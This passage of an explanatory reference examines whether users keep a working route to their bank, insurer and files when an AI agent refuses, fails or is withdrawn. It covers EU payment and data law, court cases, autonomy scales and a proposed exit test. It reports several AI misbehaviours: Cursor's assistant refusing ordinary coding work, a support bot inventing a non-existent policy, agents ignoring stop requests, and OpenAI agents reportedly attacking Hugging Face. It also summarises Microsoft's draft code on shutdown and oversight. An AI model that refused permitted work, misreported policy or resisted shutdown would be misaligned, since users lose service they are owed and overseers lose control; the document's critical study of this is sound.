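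The Act defines a customer as any person or company with a contract, so it doesn't exclude consumers. It is less clear whether a consumer agent counts as a data processing service, which the Act defines as on-demand access to shared computing resources that customers can scale up or down with little involvement from the provider. The definition covers software delivered over the internet, so a hosted agent arguably fits. But lawmakers had mainly business cloud services in mind, and consumers shouldn't rely on this reading until a regulator or court confirms it.

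Even then, the Act would help customers who choose to switch providers more than those whose provider withdraws or closes. It places no general duty on providers to keep offering a particular model, and a bankrupt provider may have no staff left to carry out a switch.

DORA comes closest to requiring a guaranteed exit. A financial firm must plan for a supplier failing or its service getting worse, identify alternatives, and be able to switch without disrupting customers. Its contract with the supplier must also include a transition period during which the supplier keeps providing the service. If Ruth's bank had used Fable 5 for an important function, it should have had such a plan in June. The company that provides Ruth's agent has no such duty unless it is also a regulated financial firm. DORA therefore protects Ruth's direct route by helping to keep her bank working when an AI model disappears,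 but it doesn't protect her agent.

A fourth law, the Digital Content Directive, gives consumers some protection when a provider changes a service. EU countries have applied its rules since January 2022. If a change leaves the consumer noticeably worse off, the provider generally has to give her reasonable advance notice, and she can end the contract without charge within 30 days. She can then usually retrieve what she created, even if it isn't personal data, but ending the contract doesn't restore access to a retired model.

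### How much notice is enough?

Users of Fable 5, Mythos 5 and GPT-4o got less notice than the 30 days a Stage 2 rollup must give, while Character.AI's users got more:

| Case | Notice | What users could do |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | None | Switch to Anthropic's other models |
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT | 15 days | Keep their chats and use newer models |
| Character.AI | 56 days from the sale notice to the expected closing | Export, delete, or stay with the new owner |
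| Stage 1 rollup, for upgrades from outside the security council | At least 7 days | Withdraw their assets |
| Stage 2 rollup, for unwanted upgrades | At least 30 days | Withdraw their assets |

As with rollups, leaving uses up part of any notice period. If a provider closed with 15 days' notice and an export took seven days to arrive, Ruth would have eight days left to check it and set up a replacement. If she had to make a formal GDPR request and the company took the full month, the data would arrive about two weeks after the service closed. A one-month legal deadline therefore can't replace an export button that works immediately.

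Providers have reasons to give less notice. Old models take up computing capacity that newer ones could use, and a company that runs out of money can't pay for its servers through a long notice period. If a model is dangerous, a month's notice can defeat the purpose of withdrawing it by giving attackers a month to use it. L2BEAT accepts a similar argument when it lets a Stage 1 security council change a rollup's code immediately.

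Anthropic disputed that Fable 5 was dangerous enough to justify the directive. It agreed that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but it wanted the law to set out a transparent process and objected that the directive gave no specific details of the security concern. Others thought the company had brought the order on itself. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes the cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus, who argued that if a company keeps describing its product as a munition, a government will eventually agree.

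An emergency that justifies switching off a model rarely justifies cutting users off from their own records. A provider can stop the model at once and still let people download files, cancel permissions and see which tasks are unfinished. Anthropic's customers kept their accounts in June because the order covered only two models. An agent company that depended entirely on Fable 5 could still have given users a list of their upcoming payments and deadlines, since displaying one doesn't require an AI model. If the company had emailed Ruth that list on the evening of 12 June, she would have had more than two weeks to arrange July's rent.

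## Getting something done when the agent refuses

Ruth can pay July's rent without the agent only if her bank takes the instruction from her. She depends on this just as much when the agent company is in good health and the answer is simply no. The refusal can come from four places:

| Refusal | Who decided | What Ruth can appeal | What route remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model declines a request | The model, following its training and the operator's rules | Usually nothing | Rephrase, try another model or do the task herself |
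| The operator suspends her account | The agent company, often through automated checks | The suspension, through the company's own process | Her own access to the bank, the wallet and the insurer |
| An automated service desk denies a claim | The underlying service, or nobody if the software invented the rule | The decision, through a complaint, a regulator or a court | A person at the service |
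| The underlying service blocks her agent | The service | Little, since most disputes are between the two companies | Her own login |

### Refusals by a model, an operator and a service desk

In March 2025 the AI assistant in Cursor, a program for writing code, stopped helping one user after about 800 lines of a racing game, with a message that he should work out the rest himself so that he would understand it. No person had made the decision, so he had nothing to appeal. The stated reason was generated text, which may not identify the rule or filter responsible. But he still had his code and could take the request to another model. Some operators provide the other model themselves. Anthropic, for example, sent Opus 4.8 the requests that Fable 5's new filter blocked.

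When a task has a deadline, such as paying the rent, the agent also has to tell the user immediately that it has declined, so that she has time to do it herself.

A suspension does more damage, because it stops every task at once and can lock the user out of their files. In December 2025 Apple locked Paris Buttfield-Addison, an Australian software author, out of his account after he tried to redeem a $500 gift card that someone had apparently tampered with. He lost access to about 20 years of photos and purchases, and ordinary support staff couldn't help. Apple restored the account after his blog post about it spread widely. Earlier that year the BBC reported that Meta had wrongly accused Instagram users of child exploitation and banned them, then reinstated several after reporters asked about their cases.

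Neither company was running an AI agent for these people. The cases also can't show how often appeals fail, because appeals that succeed quietly don't make the news. But these users got results from publicity that they didn't get from the official process.

In the EU, the Digital Services Act gives users of online platforms at least six months to contest a suspension, and the platform can't use software alone to decide the complaint. Users can also go to an outside dispute body, but its decisions aren't binding. The Act defines online platforms as services that spread their users' content to the public, which probably excludes an agent working privately for Ruth. Her rights would then come mostly from her contract, consumer law and data protection law.

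An automated service desk can refuse a request that nobody decided to refuse. In April 2025 a fault kept logging Cursor's customers out when they switched computers. The company's AI support agent, which signed its emails "Sam", told them that each subscription covered only one device, but Cursor had no such policy. Some customers cancelled before a co-founder corrected the answer on public forums.

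Patients in a class action against the American health insurer UnitedHealth allege that it used a program called nH Predict to cut off payment for nursing care. According to their complaint, more than 90% of appealed denials were reversed, but only about 0.2% of patients appealed. UnitedHealth says the program doesn't make coverage decisions. A federal judge let the contract claims go ahead in February 2025. People probably appeal the weakest denials, so the 90% figure can't be applied to the rest. Even so, an appeals process corrects very few mistakes if almost nobody uses it.

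### Amazon's attempt to keep out a shopping agent

In 2025, the AI search company Perplexity released Comet, a web browser with an optional agent, the Assistant, that can shop on Amazon through the customer's own account. Amazon had told Perplexity's chief executive beforehand that it wouldn't allow this. Browsers normally identify themselves to each website with a line of text called the user-agent string. Perplexity chose not to show in this string when the Assistant was active, which made the agent harder for Amazon to block.

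Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law. On 9 March 2026 a district judge sided with Amazon for the time being. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), the order barred Perplexity from using agents to enter Amazon's systems and required it to destroy the data those agents had collected. An appeals court suspended the order during the appeal and cancelled it on 4 August.

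The appeal depended on who "accesses" Amazon's computers when the Assistant shops. Rijo (2026) describes the system in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*. Comet runs on the customer's machine and requests pages from Amazon like any other browser. The Assistant takes screenshots of those pages and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for the next step but never contact Amazon's servers.

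In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026), Judge Smith concluded for a three-judge panel that the customer accesses Amazon, using the Assistant as a tool. He added that Amazon's reading of the law could expose customers to criminal liability for helping Perplexity access the site. The court also found only weak evidence of harm. Amazon had argued, for example, that the Assistant might not choose the best price or delivery method. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left the ruling in place on 10 September.

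The court considered two statutes and one product at an early stage of the case, and left open whether Perplexity might be liable on other grounds or on different facts. The claim in Rijo's article that retailers now face agent traffic "no statute lets them bar" therefore goes too far.

The ruling may not help Ruth, because her agent runs on its company's servers. If the agent logged in to the insurer's website, the company's computers would be contacting the insurer's directly, which Perplexity's computers never did with Amazon's. In 2016 the same court held a company called Power Ventures liable for continuing to send messages through Facebook after Facebook told it to stop, even though Facebook's users had agreed.

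The decision doesn't oblige Amazon to serve an agent, either. Smith notes that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service, so it could presumably ban agents and close the accounts of customers who use them. A customer can still log in and shop if Amazon only blocks her agent, but not if it closes her account. An exit guarantee should therefore stop a service from punishing the account holder for her choice of software, at least where the account holds something she owns, such as a gift card balance or a pending refund.

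A customer who uses an agent because she can't see the screen or control a mouse may struggle to log in herself. She may lose the whole service when the agent is blocked, so a direct route has to be accessible to her too.

### A service that has to accept the user's own instruction

For users of AI intermediaries, the equivalent of a rollup's forced inclusion is a requirement that the underlying service accept instructions directly from the user, through its own interface or a member of staff, within a fixed time.

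European banks already have something close to this duty. Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive (PSD2), a bank can't refuse an authorised payment that meets the terms of the customer's account, unless another law forbids it. This applies whether the customer sends the order herself or through a licensed payment company. Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have also had to offer instant transfers, which arrive within ten seconds at any hour. If Ruth lived there and could log in to her bank, she could pay the rent at 11:59 p.m.

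Other services are slower or have no such duty:

| Service | What it must do for the user | Time limit | If it misses the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euro-area bank | Carry out an authorised instant transfer | 10 seconds | The bank restores the money to her balance |
| Insurer in California | Reply to her messages, and accept or deny the claim | 15 days to reply, and normally 40 days to decide after she proves the claim | The state regulator can act against the insurer |
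| Online shop | Usually nothing, before it has accepted an order | None | She shops elsewhere |

The last column is the weak point. If Lighter's operator misses its 14-day deadline, any user can freeze the exchange and start withdrawing, but a claimant whose insurer misses its deadline has only grounds for a complaint while the water damage in her kitchen goes unrepaired. A stronger rule would set a consequence for missing the deadline, such as an automatic interim payment for small, documented claims.

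The user also has to know where to send the instruction. Censored Starknet users had no specified way to contact the council members who could help them, and a bank that hides its phone number creates the same problem.

### Europe's contingency rule for failed bank connections

PSD2 also lets licensed companies read a customer's account or start payments from it, with her consent. Ruth's agent company would need one of these licences or a partner that had one. Most banks connect such companies through a dedicated interface, a channel built for software. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) sets out what happens when that channel fails:

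1. If five requests in a row get no reply within 30 seconds, the payment company may presume that the interface is down.
2. The bank tells the companies that use it how it is restoring the interface and what they can do in the meantime.
3. Until the repair, they may go through the website or app that the bank's own customers use. They must still identify themselves, and they can rely on the bank's normal login checks.
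4. They keep a log of the data they see, and must justify this use of the customer website if their regulator asks.

This resembles an escape hatch in useful ways. The payment company can detect the trigger with its own measurements, and customers already use the alternative route every day.

The flaw is that regulators must exempt a bank from providing the fallback if its dedicated interface complies with the rules, has satisfied the companies that tested it, has been in wide use for three months, and is repaired promptly. *Dedicated interface*, a notice from the Belgian bank Crelan, records an exemption dated 10 September 2019, four days before the rules took full effect. Payment companies were to use only the dedicated interface from then on.

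If an exempt bank's interface stays out of order for more than two consecutive weeks, the regulator must revoke the exemption. The bank then has up to two months to set up the fallback, which it did not have to build in advance. Even if the regulator acted on the first possible day, payment companies could wait about 75 days from the original failure, and Ruth's rent would fall due at least twice in that time.

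Enforcement has been uneven too. The European Banking Authority's *Revocation of ASPSP's Exemption from the Contingency Mechanism* answers someone who had asked a national regulator to revoke a bank's exemption and complained that the reply was evasive. The authority confirmed that the regulator must revoke the exemption if the bank's dedicated interface is generally unavailable for more than two weeks while its customer website still works.

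The rule also protects the payment company more than the customer. It keeps a working agent connected to the bank when the bank has a technical fault. It doesn't help Ruth if the agent itself refuses or disappears, because she then needs her own login.

### What the new payment law would change

The EU is replacing these rules with a Payment Services Regulation. *Two EU sites, two clocks* (Berryman, 2026) reports that the Council, which represents the member states, adopted its position on 29 October by 27 votes to none. At the start of November, the law still needed a second reading in Parliament, signature and publication. The chair of Parliament's economics committee had said in May she would recommend accepting the text unamended. Radiocor's *Ue* reports that the regulation will apply in steps, 18 to 21 months after publication, so the present contingency rule should last until at least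 May 2028.

The compromise text, which the Council of the EU (2026) circulated in April, drops the guaranteed fallback. It keeps the test of five failed requests in 30 seconds and now counts error messages as failures. When an interface fails the test, the bank must repair it, tell payment companies how long the repair should take, and achieve an "optimal recovery time", which the European Banking Authority will define later. Payment companies may use another of the bank's interfaces only with the bank's permission.

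The text replaces the fallback with a requirement that the dedicated interface always be at least as available and as fast as the one the bank gives its own customers. Banks must publish quarterly figures for both interfaces. Requiring parity gives banks a good reason to prevent failures, and it would end the long gap between failure and fallback that the exemption allows. But a payment company still can't send a customer's rent during an outage, even though it is legally entitled to equal service and regulators may penalise the bank afterwards.

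Security is one reason for the change. The text says that payment companies should never engage in screen-scraping, which means reaching account data without identifying themselves. The current fallback also requires identification, but a website designed for people is poorly suited to checking which company's software is visiting.

The new text is stronger on refusals. A bank must treat an order that arrives through a payment company as if the customer had sent it directly, with the same timing, priority and charges. It may deny the company access only for documented reasons connected with unauthorised or fraudulent access, and it can't use fraud prevention as a general excuse for blocking third parties. If it denies access, it must tell the customer why, beforehand if possible, unless security or another law prevents this. It must also report the case to the regulator, which assesses it.

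European payment companies accept licensing and identify themselves, and in return banks have to deal with them. Amazon's customers have no comparable arrangement. A similar one could work for agents at insurers and public agencies, where users have rights worth protecting, but it would be harder to justify at an ordinary shop.

### Rights to reach a person

A person can understand a situation that an automated menu doesn't cover. The European Parliament's *Payment services deal* says that under the new payment rules customers must have access to human support and "not only chatbots". More general laws and proposals differ widely in what they offer:

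| Measure | When it applies | What the user gets | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | A solely automated decision has legal or similarly significant effects | A general ban with exceptions, and usually human review where an exception applies | Binding since 2018 |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | A listed high-risk system contributes to such a decision and harms the person's health, safety or rights | An explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision | Binding, but the high-risk rules have faced postponement |
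| Spain's customer service law | Basic services such as energy, water and telecoms, and large companies | A person on request, with time limits | Law since December 2025, with a year for companies to adapt |
| Keep Call Centers in America Act | US customer service calls and chats | Notice that the caller is dealing with AI, and transfer to a person in the US | A bill introduced in the Senate in July 2025 |
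| Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights | Automated systems that affect people's rights or access to important services | A human alternative and a fallback | Never binding |

Article 22 allows automated decisions that a contract requires, that the person has explicitly agreed to, or that a law authorises. In the first two cases, the company must let the person get a human involved, give their side and contest the result. If Ruth's insurer rejected her claim by software alone, she could probably demand a human review. The article can also cover suspensions. In 2023 an Amsterdam appeals court applied it to drivers whose accounts Uber had closed, because Uber's staff had played little more than a symbolic part in the decisions.

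The article doesn't apply once a person has genuinely considered the decision, even if they did so badly. A model's refusal to draft a letter would rarely have a significant enough effect for the article to apply. A company also has a month to answer a request, so the right is more useful for an insurance claim than for rent.

The AI Act's right to an explanation wouldn't help with Ruth's claim. The Act's list of high-risk systems includes tools that assess people's creditworthiness, their eligibility for public benefits, and risk and pricing in life and health insurance, but it doesn't cover claims for a burst pipe. Where the right applies, it gives the person reasons, which may help with an appeal, but it doesn't entitle them to a new decision. The right was due to take effect in August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems to as late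 as December 2027, which would leave the right with little to apply to until then.

Spain's law comes closest to forced inclusion because it sets deadlines. Companies must answer 95% of calls within three minutes on average and normally resolve complaints within 15 working days. They can't rely on automated answering alone, and customers can ask to speak to a person. The law's size thresholds, such as 250 employees or €50 million in turnover, could leave out a start-up that runs agents for thousands of people. Companies have until late December 2026 to comply, so there is no evidence yet of how well the law works.

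The United States has no general right of this kind, but some states have rules for particular decisions. Since January 2025, California has required health insurers to have a licensed doctor or other qualified professional, not AI alone, make any decision to deny care as medically unnecessary.

The Blueprint, which the Biden White House published in October 2022, had the broadest principle. It called for people to be able to opt out of automated systems where appropriate, and to reach a person quickly when a system failed, made an error or produced a result they wanted to contest. It also called for the fallback to be accessible and its staff to be trained. It created no rights, and the present administration doesn't treat it as policy, but it is still a good description of what a user needs.

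Reaching a person is useful only if that person can act. Buttfield-Addison easily reached staff at Apple, but he needed someone with the power to reopen the account. A law could require the first person a customer reaches either to settle the matter or to pass it within a set time to someone who can.

### Some refusals are right

Suppose Ruth asks her agent to add an undamaged dishwasher to her insurance claim about a pipe. The agent should refuse, and no exit path should force it or any other model to write a letter claiming for the dishwasher. She is still entitled to a decision about the pipe, so the insurer must deal with her about that.

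The guarantee should cover what the user owns or is entitled to: her balance, coins and files, a payment she has authorised, and a decision on a valid claim. It shouldn't cover a model's labour, a trade at a particular price or the convenience of shopping through an agent. This limit also addresses the worry that exits would weaken AI safety rules. A person who wants help with a cyberattack isn't entitled to that help, so the guarantee wouldn't cover it.

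It also settles who should make the difficult decisions. If the agent company suspects that a transfer is fraudulent, it can decline to send it and tell Ruth why, but it shouldn't be able to stop her from asking the bank. The bank may also suspect fraud, or a court may have frozen the account, and bypassing the agent shouldn't override either of them. But a bank answers to a regulator and often has to give reasons, while Ruth can't appeal a model's refusal.

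The hard case is when the agent refuses because it has correctly recognised that a swindler is deceiving Ruth, since the direct route then lets her send him the money. A permanent veto would protect her, but it would also block her whenever the agent was wrong. A warning and a short delay at the bank would give her time to reconsider without taking away the decision.

### Keeping impostors out

A route that works without the agent's cooperation can also work for someone pretending to be Ruth. In 2019, security researcher James Pavur tested one such route, the GDPR's right of access, by requesting his fiancée's data from 150 organisations, with her agreement. Of those that held her data, about a quarter sent it without verifying who was asking.

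Staff can be deceived as well. In July 2025, the American cleaning products maker Clorox sued the company that ran its IT help desk. It alleged that help desk workers had given a hacker new passwords in 2023 without checking his identity, and put the damage at $380 million. The help desk company denies it was to blame. A right to reach a person would be dangerous if that person could grant whatever a caller persuaded them to.

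The usual defences are identity checks and delays, but an agent weakens some of the checks. If Ruth's agent can read her email and text messages, a code sent to either doesn't prove that she is present, because the agent or a thief who has taken it over could read the code. The direct route needs something the agent has never had, such as a bank card and PIN, a security key or a visit to a branch.

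A delay gives the real owner time to see an alert and cancel. Let $q$ be the share of requests that come from impostors, $n$ the chance that the owner reacts in time, $S$ the amount an impostor would steal and $K$ the cost of the delay to an honest user. A delay reduces expected losses if

$$q\,n\,S > (1-q)\,K.$$

Suppose one request in 1,000 comes from an impostor who would take $5,000, and a 24-hour delay lets 80% of owners stop the theft. The delay saves $4 per request on average, so it is worthwhile if it costs an honest user less than about $4. Moving savings to a new account can usually wait a day at almost no cost. Late rent costs Ruth $80, and an impostor gains nothing by paying her landlord, so $S$ is close to zero and there is no reason to delay that payment. Delays should apply to new recipients, new devices and higher limits, but not to payments to familiar recipients.

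The EU's new payment rules use delays in this way. Under the Council of the EU's text, when a customer asks online to raise her spending limit, the increase takes effect after four hours by default. She can shorten the delay or opt out, but that change is also delayed, so a thief can't switch the protection off immediately. The text also requires a delay before a banking app works on an additional device, because someone who has stolen a customer's login details may try to install the app on his own phone.

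If Ruth waited until the agent failed, with the rent due that night, a new phone and a low transfer limit could stop her under these rules as effectively as they stop a thief. If she installs the app and sets the limit while the agent is still working, the delays won't hurt her.

### Losing the ability to act directly

After two years of letting an agent pay the rent, Ruth may no longer know how to pay it herself. Direct evidence about people who use AI agents for errands is scarce, but researchers have studied the loss of skills in other work.

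A team led by Krzysztof Budzyń reported in 2025 on four Polish medical centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths during colonoscopies. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without the AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after, a fall of about a fifth. The study wasn't randomised, so differences between the patients or a change in workload could account for some of the fall.

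Some skills fade faster than others. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues asked 16 airline pilots to fly a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots' ability to scan instruments and fly by hand was mostly intact, even if they seldom practised. They had more trouble working out where they were without the map display, deciding what to do next and recognising a failed instrument. By analogy, Ruth could probably still type in a payment, but she would be more likely to have lost track of what she owes, to whom, and what the agent last told the insurer.

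Someone who has always relied on an agent for a task may never have learned to do it. In a 2026 experiment by Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin, 52 mostly junior programmers learned an unfamiliar programming library, half of them with an AI assistant. The assisted group averaged 50% on a test afterwards, compared with 67% for the others. Within the assisted group, those who asked the assistant for explanations tended to do better than those who just handed it the work. The experiment covered one short session, so it can't show whether the gap would last.

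A written fallback isn't enough to make up for this. Ethan Larsen and colleagues examined 76 safety reports from American hospitals whose electronic records had gone down. In 46% of the reports, there was no backup procedure or staff hadn't followed it. Hospitals are more likely to file reports when something goes wrong, so the share across all outages may be lower.

Practice helps more when it is frequent. In a 2019 trial, Robert Anderson and colleagues randomly assigned hospital nurses to practise resuscitation on a dummy every one, three, six or twelve months. After a year, 58% of the monthly group performed excellently, compared with 26%, 21% and 15% of the three-, six- and twelve-month groups. Only 167 of the 244 participants finished the trial. Ruth probably needs less practice than a nurse does, because she can read the bank's instructions, while resuscitation is a physical skill that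 people have to perform at once.

One payment a year may still be too few, partly because the bank could change its app or her registered phone number could go out of date between payments. Her agent could prepare every third rent payment and leave her to send it through the bank's own app a few days before it is due.

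## Judging schemes for agent autonomy by their exits

Before signing up for an agent, Ruth would want to know whether she could still pay her rent and pursue her claim without it. The usual grades for agents' autonomy don't cover this.

### What moves an agent up a level

Scales of autonomy are older than AI agents. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a method for companies to sort the agents they build by risk, traces them to ten levels that Sheridan and Verplank defined for remote-controlled undersea work. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) sorts the modern scales by whether they measure the agent's performance, the agent's role or the user's role.

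Feng, McDonald and Zhang grade the user's role in the scheme they wrote for the Knight First Amendment Institute:

| Level | User's role | What the agent does | How the user can intervene |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Helps when asked | Makes the plans and approves any action the agent suggests |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and does some tasks itself | Can edit its work or take over at any time |
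| 3 | Consultant | Leads the work and asks for advice | Can pause it and request changes, but may be unable to take over |
| 4 | Approver | Asks only when it is stuck or the action is consequential | Can approve, reject or supply a missing password |
| 5 | Observer | Makes every decision | Can read the logs and use an emergency off switch |

The "operator" at Level 1 is the user, not the company that runs the agent.

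Ruth's agent would move from Level 3 to Level 4, without any change to its model, if its company stopped asking her to comment on the agent's plans and asked her only to approve payments.

To check a developer's claim about an agent's autonomy level, Feng and colleagues propose running the agent on a set of tasks without help. If it reaches a chosen success rate, it is at Level 5. Otherwise, a standby user starts giving approvals, then advice, and so on until the agent reaches that rate. The help it needed determines its level. The result depends on the chosen rate. An agent that completes 80% of its tasks alone and 95% with approvals is at Level 5 if the target is 80%, but Level 4 if the target is 90%.

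An outside body could then certify the highest level at which the agent may work. The certificate would cover only the tools and setting the body tested, so the developer would have to renew it after adding, for example, a tool that can change a database.

Other schemes from 2026 build on the same idea. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* adopts the five user roles and calls for stricter governance at the higher levels. *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* defines its own five levels, AL0 to AL4, based on four dimensions of authority that software teams can shift from people to AI.

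### Approvals and takeover in a real product

Feng and colleagues place OpenAI's Operator, a web-browsing agent released in January 2025, at Level 2. OpenAI designed it to ask for confirmation before significant actions, such as placing an order, and to hand the browser to the user for passwords and payment details. The company also trained it to decline some sensitive tasks, including banking transactions.

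The user could take over at any point, but the browser ran on OpenAI's servers. If those servers had failed, she would have lost the takeover control too. To finish an order without OpenAI, she would have needed her own browser and her own login at the shop. OpenAI replaced the product with an agent inside ChatGPT later that year.

A default setting can change an agent's level of autonomy. When Anthropic made automated review the default in its coding agent, users who accepted it moved towards Level 5 because software took over most of the approvals, but their means of recovering unfinished work stayed the same.

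### Microsoft's draft code and Nadella's emergency brake

On 14 September 2026 Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for MAI, its in-house family of models. Reuters' *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026) reports that the public had six weeks to comment. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, called the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents a "warning shot".

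The draft deals mainly with how a model should behave when people try to control it. According to Hennis (2026), in *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second*, its requirements include the following:

- A model must never resist interruption, correction or shutdown.
- Autonomous work has an agreed stopping condition, and the model needs fresh authorisation to continue past it.
- Web pages, files and messages from other AI systems have no authority over the model by default.
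- The model must not hide what it has done from human auditors.
- If it could complete a task only by meaningfully violating the code, it must fail the task.

A model that followed these rules would have stopped when Summer Yue told it to. But the rules describe intended behaviour, and the earlier tests of stop requests show how far actual behaviour can differ. Microsoft describes the code as a north star, not a guarantee, and wasn't yet using the draft in training. It plans a revised version towards the end of the year to guide the models it develops from 2027.

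The draft also ranks the code above the policies of the company that builds a product on the model, and those policies above the user's preferences. If Ruth's agent company told the model not to help customers move to a competitor, the model would presumably follow that policy over her request, unless another part of the code prevented it. Hennis notes that the ranking doesn't change anyone's duties under law or contract, so the company would still have to answer a formal request for her data.

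The rule about failing tasks makes an exit more important. An agent that works around a bank's security check to pay Ruth's rent is dangerous, so Microsoft is right to want the model to stop. But when the model stops as designed, the rent is still due and Ruth has to pay it herself.

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, argued in an article on 10 October that companies should treat any advanced model like an insider who might make mistakes or fall under an attacker's control (Constantin, 2026, *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised*). Engineers can't trace a model's behaviour to its training data or weights the way they can trace a fault in traditional software to a particular piece of code. Nadella therefore wants controls outside the model, including an "emergency brake" that lets an authorised person pause the model or shut it down mid-task.

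But Nadella was writing for companies, and the company would normally choose the authorised person. Ruth could use the brake to stop her own agent only if the company gave her access.

Another of his seven principles, that no important outcome should depend on a single model, comes closer to providing an exit. A company could meet it by keeping a second model ready, but that wouldn't help Ruth if the company closed her account.

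The Ethereum Foundation's Mandate calls for systems without "centralized intermediaries or kill switches", which seems to conflict with having a brake. The two are compatible if the brake stops only the agent. For example, a bank can cut off a misbehaving agent and still accept a payment from the agent's owner.

### Two separate axes

Autonomy levels measure how much an agent may do without its user, while L2BEAT's rollup stages measure what users can do without the operator. The two scales are easy to confuse because both rise as people lose the power to intervene. In a rollup, the security council loses most of its power to override the code between Stages 1 and 2, so Stage 2 gives users the most protection from the people who run the rollup. With an agent, the user loses the power to approve or refuse its actions between Levels 4 and 5, and is left with an off switch provided by the people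 who run the agent.

An agent can have any combination of the two:

| | Ruth can manage without the operator | Ruth needs the operator |
|---|---|---|
| The agent asks before acting | It prepares payments, and she sends them from her bank's app | It asks her to approve every trade but holds the only key |
| The agent acts alone | It trades from a small wallet that she can empty at any time | It trades as it likes and holds the only key |

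Even an agent with little autonomy can leave its user dependent. *Defining AI Agents* lists over-reliance as a risk at Level 1. If Ruth writes every letter to her insurer herself but keeps the whole file in an assistant that only checks her spelling, she loses the file if the assistant is discontinued.

More autonomy can weaken an exit that used to work. Feng and colleagues warn that Level 4 agents create security risks by storing users' credentials. Users who stop logging in also get out of practice. Before raising an agent's level for a task, a company should therefore have the user complete that task once without the agent.

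Surveys of agents already include some of the information that a separate grade for exits would need. Algithami sorts blockchain agents into five patterns: reading data, proposing transactions, acting under delegated authority, signing transactions alone and working in groups. Moving from delegated authority to signing alone can change both the agent's autonomy and the user's exit, because the agent gains independence and may also gain the key. But the survey also compares more than 20 systems on 13 features, including custody, the agent's permissions and how users recover from failures.

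### A test for exits

The test below, and the grades that follow from it, are this reference's own. No regulator or standards body has adopted them. The test has seven questions, each of which an outsider can answer by watching a user or reading a document:

1. Who can trigger the exit? The user should be able to start it with things she already has, such as a bank card or a root key.
2. Does it work with the operator absent? A tester blocks the agent company's app, website and emails on the user's devices, then asks her to finish the task.
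3. What does it recover? The tester lists everything the user owns or is owed beforehand, and notes what is missing at the end.
4. How long does it take? The clock runs until the landlord has the rent, the user controls the coins or the insurer has confirmed that it will deal with her.
5. How much notice comes before a change? If the company can change its terms or software immediately, the answer is none, whatever it has promised.
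6. Who can override it? The answer should name everyone who can block, delay or reverse the exit, including the bank and the courts.
7. When did someone last try it? A date and a result are better evidence than a help page. Polygon promised that forced transactions would stay enabled permanently, and they did not.

Judging a scheme by its exits means taking the agent away and checking whether the user succeeds, unlike the evaluation that Feng and colleagues propose, which adds a user's help until the agent succeeds.

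The time an exit takes means little without a deadline. Let $T$ be the time between the agent's failure and the deadline, $s$ the time before the user notices, and $e$ the time the exit takes. Her spare time is

$$m = T - s - e.$$

Suppose Ruth's agent stops working 72 hours before her rent is due, and she needs 24 hours to set up the bank's app on a new phone. If she notices the failure after 30 hours, she has 18 hours to spare, but if she notices after 60, the rent is 12 hours late. An alert from the bank that a regular payment hasn't gone out could help her as much as a faster exit.

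Each task gets its own grade:

- Guaranteed: the user can finish the exit before the deadline without the operator. The operator can't block it, or change it before she has had time to leave, and she has used it successfully in the past six months.
- Conditional: the exit may well work, but at least one of those requirements is missing or unknown.
- None: she can't do it without the operator.

Six months is a judgement, and a difficult task might need more practice. An average across tasks would be misleading, because a perfect exit for Ruth's coins won't get her an answer from the insurer.

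### Three versions of Ruth's agent

In the first version, Ruth uses a hosted assistant that stores her passwords for the bank, a crypto exchange and the insurer's website. It can also read the email account that receives her login codes.

In the second, she gives the agent limited permissions that she can revoke. It can use her bank account only to pay her landlord, and it can trade up to $100 a day from a smart account whose root key she holds. She pays every third month's rent herself and uses the root key twice a year to renew the trading permission. The insurer sends her a copy of every letter.

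In the third, she has moved all her money, including the rent, to a crypto account, and only the agent has the key. It asks for her approval before every transaction.

| Question | Stored passwords | Revocable limits | Agent holds the only key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can trigger the exit? | Ruth, if she still knows her passwords | Ruth | Only the agent, for her money |
| Does it work with the operator absent? | Probably, though she has never checked | Yes, but the insurer has to respond | Not for her money |
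| What does it recover? | Money and coins, but not files that only the assistant has | Money, coins and the claim file | Her contact with the insurer |
| How long does it take? | Minutes, or days if she has to reset a login | Usually minutes for rent and coins, and up to two weeks or so for the insurer | It never finishes |
| How much notice comes before a change? | Whatever the company's terms promise | The company can't change the smart account without her | Notice helps only while the agent will return the money |
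| Who can override it? | The company, the three services and the courts | The three services and the courts | Whoever controls the agent |
| When did someone last try it? | Never | Within three months for rent and six for coins | Never |

The resulting grades are:

| | Rent | Coins | Insurance claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored passwords | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional |
| Revocable limits | Guaranteed | Guaranteed | Conditional |
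| Agent holds the only key | None | None | Conditional |

The main weakness of stored passwords is that the company can override Ruth's exit. Because the assistant can read her login codes, the company or a thief who broke into its systems could change her passwords before she did. To remove the assistant's access, she would have to change all three passwords and end any open sessions. If the bank sent its codes to a device the assistant can't read and she paid the rent herself once, the grade for rent would probably rise to guaranteed.

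The grade for coins in the second version depends on who can change the smart account's code. If the agent company could replace the code immediately, it could remove her root key, and the grade would fall to conditional. The grade for her claim can't rise above conditional because she can't force the insurer to decide on time.

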